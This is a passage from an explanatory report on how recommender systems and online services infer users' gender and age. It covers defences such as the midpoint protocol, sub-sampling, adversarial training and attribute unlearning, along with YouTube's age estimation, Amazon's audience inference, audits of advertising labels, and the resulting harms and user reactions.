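2. The user's own device subtracts δ from the rating if the user is a man, and adds it if the user is a woman.
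3. The service receives only the adjusted ratings, and estimates the user's tastes from them.

The table applies this to the three films from the earlier worked example.

| | δ | User's rating | Reply if the user is a man | Reply if the user is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film P | 0.2 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Film Q | −0.1 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Film R | 0.3 | 4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

In the model, men rate film P 0.2 stars above the midpoint and women 0.2 below it, apart from the effects of taste and noise. After the adjustment, replies from both groups centre on the midpoint. Replies from a man and a woman with the same tastes therefore have identical distributions, so no algorithm can use them to tell the two apart. This holds even if the service knows the protocol, retrains on the replies or asks the user to return many times.

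The guarantee applies only when comparing people with the same tastes. If men and women also differ in their taste factors, and not only in the type effect, the replies will still reveal something about gender. The claim by Ioannidis and colleagues that an attacker can do no better than 50% is true only for groups of equal size. On MovieLens, always guessing "male" would do better.

They also prove the protocol is the best possible in two respects. First, no other protocol with the same guarantee lets the service estimate tastes more accurately. If one did, the service could take the midpoint replies, add δ back as though every user were a man, and run the better protocol on the result. Because the better protocol hides gender, its output would be the same for men and women. The service would then have a more accurate estimate than the best one possible from the midpoint replies, which is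 a contradiction.

Second, the service cannot reveal less than δ without losing accuracy. If it sent the same message about two films with different values of δ, hiding gender for both would require replies that look the same for very different tastes, and the service's worst-case error would have no limit. The service can still keep the rest of its model private, which matters to a company that does not want users to be able to copy its recommender.

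### Hiding which films a user rated

The midpoint protocol adjusts the scores but doesn't hide which films the user rated, so on MovieLens and Flixster it stopped only the attack that ignores the list of rated films. Ioannidis and colleagues therefore added sub-sampling, in which the user's device holds back some ratings at random. If 30% of women and 15% of men have rated a film, a woman's device reports her rating half the time and a man's device always reports his. The service then receives a rating from 15% of each group.

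Holding back ratings without adjusting the scores had the opposite result, stopping the other attacks but leaving the score-only attack with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.71. This confirms that the scores and the choice of films each reveal gender on their own.

With both parts in place, the AUCs for gender and age on the film datasets fell to between 0.50 and 0.55. For example, the AUC of logistic regression for gender on MovieLens fell from 0.82 to 0.54. The error in predicted ratings rose by at most 5%, compared with about 15% when Ioannidis and colleagues replaced each rating with the film's average. The median user withheld roughly a tenth of their ratings on Flixster and a quarter on MovieLens, and nobody withheld more than half.

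They also tested 365 heavy raters from Politics-and-TV. Most had rated all 50 shows, so which shows they had rated revealed little about them. Adjusting the scores was enough to lower the AUCs for gender and party to about 0.5, and the prediction error rose by 2%.

The guarantee for sub-sampling assumes that people choose films independently within each gender, but real users do not. Suppose everyone who has rated a film has also rated its sequel, and women's devices independently report each of the two half of the time. Men report both films or neither, so anyone who reports exactly one must be a woman. A neural network trained on these reports could learn this pattern, but logistic regression could not, because each film on its own is equally common in both groups. Ioannidis and colleagues trained all their classifiers, including a non-linear SVM, on unaltered data, so their experiments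 do not test for this weakness.

The protocol also needs the service to cooperate and the user's device to know the user's gender. BlurMe and PerBlur need the gender too, so they can pick the opposite gender's list. If the service ran BlurMe or PerBlur itself, it could protect users against thieves and later owners, but it would first have to know or infer the gender it was hiding.

### Adversarial training

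Another group of defences leaves the ratings unchanged and alters what the recommender learns from them. In adversarial training, a second model, called the adversary, is trained alongside the recommender to infer gender from the user embeddings. The recommender's parameters are adjusted both to make good recommendations and to make the adversary fail. Resheff and colleagues applied this method to the embeddings they had attacked.

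The adversary's failure does not prove that the information is gone. Suppose each user is represented by one number, which is 0 for women and equally likely to be −1 or 1 for men. The average is 0 for both groups, so a linear adversary finds nothing. But a small neural network trained afterwards would learn that every nonzero number belongs to a man, and would classify every user correctly. A fair test therefore freezes the finished recommender and trains a new attacker on it.

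The 2022 study *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* ran this test on its own system, Adv-MultVAE. The new attackers recovered much less about gender from Adv-MultVAE than from the ordinary recommender, but the recommendations became slightly worse. A 2024 extension uses the same approach to remove gender and age together.

*Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (2019) also protects several attributes at once (three), whereas BlurMe has to treat each separately. Its system, RAP, has no information about which inference model the attacker will use. The attack had a lower AUC against RAP than against BlurMe. Adding noise for differential privacy protected the attributes only indirectly.

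Slokom and colleagues say the evidence that RAP outperforms BlurMe is weak. When the two were compared, BlurMe damaged the recommendations far more than it did in their own tests or in the original BlurMe study. They suspect that nobody had adapted BlurMe to the different attack. RAP protects embeddings and recommendations, while BlurMe protects the ratings.

### Attribute unlearning and RAID

A company may want to remove an attribute from a recommender it has already trained. The post-training method of Chen and colleagues adjusts the user embeddings to bring the distributions of groups, such as men and women, closer together while largely preserving the recommendations.

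Matching the distributions of men's and women's embeddings is a better aim than defeating one adversary. If the distributions were exactly the same, no attacker could beat the majority baseline, however much they retrained. In practice the match is approximate and can be checked only on the users in the data. If the best possible attacker had a balanced accuracy of 55%, the largest gap between men and women in the probability of any set of embeddings would be 10 percentage points.

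RAID, a 2025 method by Feng and colleagues, does the matching during training. It finds a common distribution between the groups and moves every group towards it, while limiting the loss in recommendation quality. They argue that this is more stable than adversarial training, in which two models are trained against each other and may never converge. They report better protection than earlier methods, including post-training unlearning.

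These studies use a stronger test than the obfuscation studies because they train the attacker on the same kind of numbers it attacks. Chen and colleagues trained their attackers on 80% of users, while *FedAU2* (2025) trains its attacker on only 20% and tests it on the rest. That is closer to conditions on a site where few people state their gender, but it makes the defence look better. *LEGO* (2025), which removes several attributes at once, trains a separate attacker for each attribute on a "shadow" dataset. This dataset stands in for the full data, which a real attacker would not have.

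*FedAU2* also shows that attackers can use more than embeddings. It protects a federated recommender, in which users' devices train the model and send updates to a server instead of ratings. In one test, the server stores these updates and, after 100 rounds, uses them to attack the users again. Removing gender and age information from the embeddings would not by itself stop an attacker from using the updates to work out what someone had rated.

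Unlearning and RAID can stop a business partner who receives an ordinary service's embeddings from inferring users' gender or age, but the service still holds the ratings and can train a classifier on them.

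## Inference by services in use, and what users make of it

Two large companies have described how they infer age or gender from what people watch, search for and buy. YouTube estimates age to find users under 18, and Amazon infers gender to choose advertisements. Neither company's description includes an error rate, so most of what outsiders know about mistakes comes from complaints, press reports and a few audits.

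### YouTube's age estimation

YouTube announced in July 2025 that it would use machine learning to estimate whether US users are over or under 18, as it already did in some other countries. The rollout began on August 13, according to Android Authority (2025), a technology news site. YouTube started with a small group of users and now applies the model to all US accounts. It also uses the model in Australia, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area.

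YouTube gives three examples of the signals it uses: the types of videos a user searches for, the categories of videos they have watched, and the age of the account. The full list may be longer. *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025) describes the inputs as signals that Google already associates with an account. Android Authority also lists the apps a user has downloaded. YouTube does not explain in its announcement how much weight each signal gets or whose ages the model learned from.

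Categories are less detailed than a list of titles, but they can be enough to infer gender. On MovieLens, Strucks could rank users by gender almost as well from genre counts as from the full list of films.

YouTube asks for a birth date at sign-up but applies its age-estimation model whatever date the user entered, because a child can type a false one. A user who declared an age of 30 can therefore lose adult settings based on their viewing history.

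When the model estimates that a user is under 18, YouTube blocks age-restricted videos, stops personalised advertising, turns on break and bedtime reminders, and limits repeated recommendations of some kinds of content. If the user makes videos, YouTube sets new uploads to private by default and doesn't let the user earn money from gifts on vertical livestreams. According to Brooks, Google also turns off Timeline in Google Maps and blocks adults-only apps in the Play store.

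### Adults whom YouTube takes for minors

Google notifies these users by email and in its products. An adult can correct the mistake with a government ID, a selfie or a credit card. Anyone who does nothing keeps the restricted version.

Android Authority found many complaints on Reddit from adults whom YouTube had flagged as minors, and considered the system prone to such errors. Android Central's *YouTube's age verification system is back to calling adults kids* describes another wave of complaints, some from users who tried to prove their age and could not. Some said their accounts were more than 18 years old. If so, the account's age alone should have been almost enough to show that the user was an adult, and the model must have given other signals more weight.

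These complaints show that the model makes errors, but not how often, because people it classified correctly have little reason to post. YouTube itself would struggle to count the minors its model mistakes for adults, because they, unlike adults mistaken for minors, have no reason to report the error.

Even a very good classifier would flag many adults as under 18, because most users are adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and that the classifier has an AUC of 0.98, well above the 0.906 that logistic regression reached for age on MovieLens. The table gives the results at three cutoffs, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group.

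| Cutoff | Minors flagged (of 100) | Adults flagged (of 900) | Share of flagged users who are adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 72 | 9 | 11% |
| Middle | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Aggressive | 97 | 135 | 58% |

A company under pressure to protect children will tend to choose the bottom row, where most of the people it flags are adults. The choice between the rows is a policy decision, and better machine learning can reduce the trade-off but not remove it.

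Film benchmarks give little idea of the real error rate. Bhagat and colleagues compared users aged 18 to 35 with older ones, and only 222 of the 6,040 users in MovieLens 1M are under 18. The boundary at 18 is also hard to detect, since tastes don't change abruptly at that age. One of the users in Android Central's report had just turned 18 when YouTube flagged the account.

### Amazon's audiences of men and women

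Amazon's description of its advertising comes closer to the four-step recipe used in research. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to explain how they profile consumers. In its report of March 2026, Amazon (2026) gives the example of inferring a customer's gender from interactions with its store:

1. Amazon knows the gender of some customers.
2. It measures how closely another customer's behaviour, such as purchases and searches, correlates with theirs.
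3. On that basis it can assign the customer to an audience such as "Males".
4. When the customer streams a show on Prime Video, Amazon may select an ad that an advertiser wants men to see.

The customers in step 1 are labelled users, and purchases and searches replace ratings. Amazon's description is the clearest statement from a large service that it can do commercially what the MovieLens experiments did in research. Amazon writes that it "might" infer gender this way, but does not disclose how many customers it has labelled or how often the labels are right.

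Amazon also uses viewing and reading records to choose ads, including videos watched on Prime Video, books read on Kindle, and how long and how often a customer streams. Some audiences follow a simple rule. A comedy audience, for instance, could include anyone who has streamed a comedy in the last 180 days. Others come from a model. Amazon can look for customers whose shopping histories resemble those of customers who have registered a luxury vehicle, and treat them as likely owners too.

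Amazon replaces names and other direct identifiers with pseudonyms before it makes these inferences. As with the Netflix ratings, hiding names does not prevent the inferences.

In the EU, Amazon draws these inferences only for customers who have agreed to personalised ads. The public version of the report blacks out the share who agree. Amazon rates the overall risks as low in its own assessment.

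In a companion report on recommendations in the store itself, Amazon (2026) says it infers only which new products a customer might want, keeps the resulting profiles for at most 13 months, and lets customers opt out. By Amazon's account, then, it uses a European customer's inferred gender for advertising but not for the store's recommendations.

### The profiles that Amazon shows to shoppers

American customers can see some of Amazon's other guesses on About You, a page introduced in May 2026 that lets them view and edit the details behind their recommendations. Amazon says these details come from purchases, searches, saved lists, the customer's product reviews, and conversations with its assistant, Alexa for Shopping.

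The page drew wide attention in October 2026, after one customer found the entry "has flat buttocks" about herself. Her post had more than a million views in under a day, according to *Amazon keeps a secret list of guesses about you* (Komando, 2026). *A les fesses plates* (Loupia, 2026) reports an entry describing another customer's husband as having thin legs. Other entries were ordinary, such as that a customer probably owned a particular brand of robot vacuum cleaner.

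The customer suspected that a pair of leggings had prompted the remark. Arntz (2026), in *Amazon has an uncomfortably personal profile on you*, treats this as the customer's guess, while Komando presents it as fact. Only Amazon can check which purchase, search or conversation produced the entry.

None of the entries in these three accounts gives a customer's own gender or age, so the accounts don't show how well Amazon infers either, but one illustrates a source of error. Komando's profile had a single entry, a liking for the sports teams of the University of Southern California (USC). Komando had attended a different university and had bought the merchandise for a son who studied at USC. Presents can cause the same kind of error in a classifier that infers gender or age from purchases.

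Arntz, who writes for the security company Malwarebytes, found that customers can delete entries one at a time but found no way to switch the inferences off. The opt-out in Amazon's European report suggests that whether customers can do so may depend on where they live. Deleting an entry does not delete the purchases, and Amazon does not explain on its page whether it could draw the same conclusion from them again.

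### Audits of advertising labels

Outsiders can check a company's labels by asking people for their real gender and age. In *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018), Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues compared the gender and age that Google displayed for 501 people with their own answers. Google often displayed no inference, but the ones it did display were typically correct. A company that leaves out doubtful cases will look more accurate than a classifier that has to label everybody, like those in the MovieLens experiments. An audit therefore needs to report both the share of people labelled and the share of labels that are right.

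Labels sold by data brokers, firms that trade in personal data, did worse. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019), Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers. Buying an audience raised the chance of reaching someone with the desired attribute by between 0% and 77% on average, compared with picking people at random. If half the population were men, an audience sold as male would be 50% men at the low end and about 89% at the high end. The brokers built their profiles largely from web browsing, so the result does not apply directly to a service that tracks its own customers.

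A more recent audit, *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), examined what platforms disclose about their labels. It used 48,511 notices headed "Why am I seeing this ad?", which volunteers in Germany collected with a browser extension on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these notices to give the main reasons why a person saw an ad. Demographics, time and location were among the most common reasons.

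The notices did not make the labels easy to check:

- YouTube's were largely generic and did not separate what the advertiser had chosen from what the platform had inferred.
- In controlled tests on YouTube, some of the targeting criteria never appeared in the notice.
- Google also has to keep a public archive of ads, and 46.5% of the targeting attributes that it showed to users were missing there.

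A woman shown an ad because Google has labelled her female would therefore have trouble finding out whether Google took the label from her account or inferred it from her viewing. Benzaamia and colleagues did not test whether the labels were correct, and doing so still requires surveying the people labelled.

### Why accuracy can be lower in use

Gifts and shared logins weaken the evidence in a user's history more than their number suggests, because they count as evidence for the wrong gender. Suppose that a fifth of the records in every account belong to, or are meant for, someone of the other gender. Of every ten records, on average eight then indicate the user's gender and two indicate the other, which leaves the net evidence of six. If every record carries equal and independent evidence, a classifier's AUC would fall from 0.87 on histories without such records to about 0.75.

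Such records are probably more common in a shop's data than on a film-rating site, because people buy for the whole household.

Commercial systems also have to label people whom researchers usually leave out, such as new users with few records. Companies may also have goals other than accuracy. YouTube has reason to accept wrongly flagging some adults if it misses fewer children, while an advertiser selling razors may be content with an audience that is 70% men if it is large and cheap to reach.

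Once people know that a service classifies them by their history, some will change what they search for or use a separate account, and the model will be applied to behaviour unlike what it was trained on. Teenagers who want adult settings have a particular incentive to do this.

Other differences favour YouTube, which can combine searches, viewing and how long an account has existed, and has far more users to learn from than the 6,040 in MovieLens 1M. Its accuracy in use could therefore be higher than on the benchmarks for people who have long histories and don't share their accounts, and lower for everyone else.

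### What people expect, and what they do

Many people do not know that such profiles exist. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), the Pew Research Center directed US Facebook users to the page where the company listed the interests and traits it had assigned to them. Of these users, 74% had not known about the list, 51% were uncomfortable with it and 27% called it inaccurate. At least 24% were uncomfortable with a list they did not call inaccurate, so correcting errors would not remove their discomfort. The Facebook list drew on much more than viewing or ratings, and awareness may have grown since.

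The reaction to About You fits that pattern only loosely. Users mostly shared the entries as jokes, and journalists responded with instructions for finding and editing the page. These posts favour absurd entries over correct but ordinary ones, such as a brand of coffee, so the October examples cannot show how accurate the profiles are or how most customers felt about them.

Amazon has better evidence about behaviour. It told the EU how many customers had turned off profiling-based recommendations by the end of 2025, but that number is also redacted in the public version.

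An adult whom YouTube flags as a minor can accept the restrictions or verify their age, which means giving Google a document, an image of their face or a card number that it may not have had before. Amazon likewise invites customers to correct wrong guesses on About You by supplying the right details, so users of both services remedy an unwanted inference by disclosing more.

### Harms on record and harms feared

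The best-documented harm is to adults whom YouTube mistakes for minors. Under its rules, they lose access to some videos until they verify their age, and creators among them lose income from livestream gifts. The reports of failed verification come from users, and nobody has independently checked them. Some Amazon customers were embarrassed by its entries, but they were partly responsible because they had published the entries themselves.

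In *What YouTube's AI "Age Estimator" Gets Wrong*, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, warns that uploading an ID ends a user's anonymity and creates a store of documents that hackers will want. The group points to a recent breach at an age-verification provider, which makes the danger credible but is not evidence of a leak at Google. It also cites studies in which age estimators made more mistakes about people of colour. Such errors are typical of software that analyses faces, so they probably affect the selfie check more than the analysis of viewing histories.

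People whose gender is labeled wrongly could miss offers that advertisers show only to the other group. Komando says that Amazon's guesses affect which deals customers see, but gives no example of someone who missed one.

Estimating age from behaviour also faces a legal objection that does not depend on errors. Shaffique, a researcher at Leiden University, argues that the practice deserves strict scrutiny and may be disproportionate, and therefore unlawful. Shaffique names TikTok, Meta and Google as companies that do it, possibly with profiling systems they had already built for commercial purposes. On this view, convenience cannot justify the practice when effective and more private ways of verifying age exist.

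Google says it runs the model on data it already holds and asks users for proof of age only when necessary. At the middle cutoff in the earlier example, 45 of every 900 adults would have to prove their age, whereas a universal check would require all 900 to do so. But the model analyses the histories of all 1,000 users, including those who would rather have shown a card once. The two sides weigh these burdens differently, and part of their disagreement is the older dispute over whether inferring something from a person's data is itself a violation of privacy.
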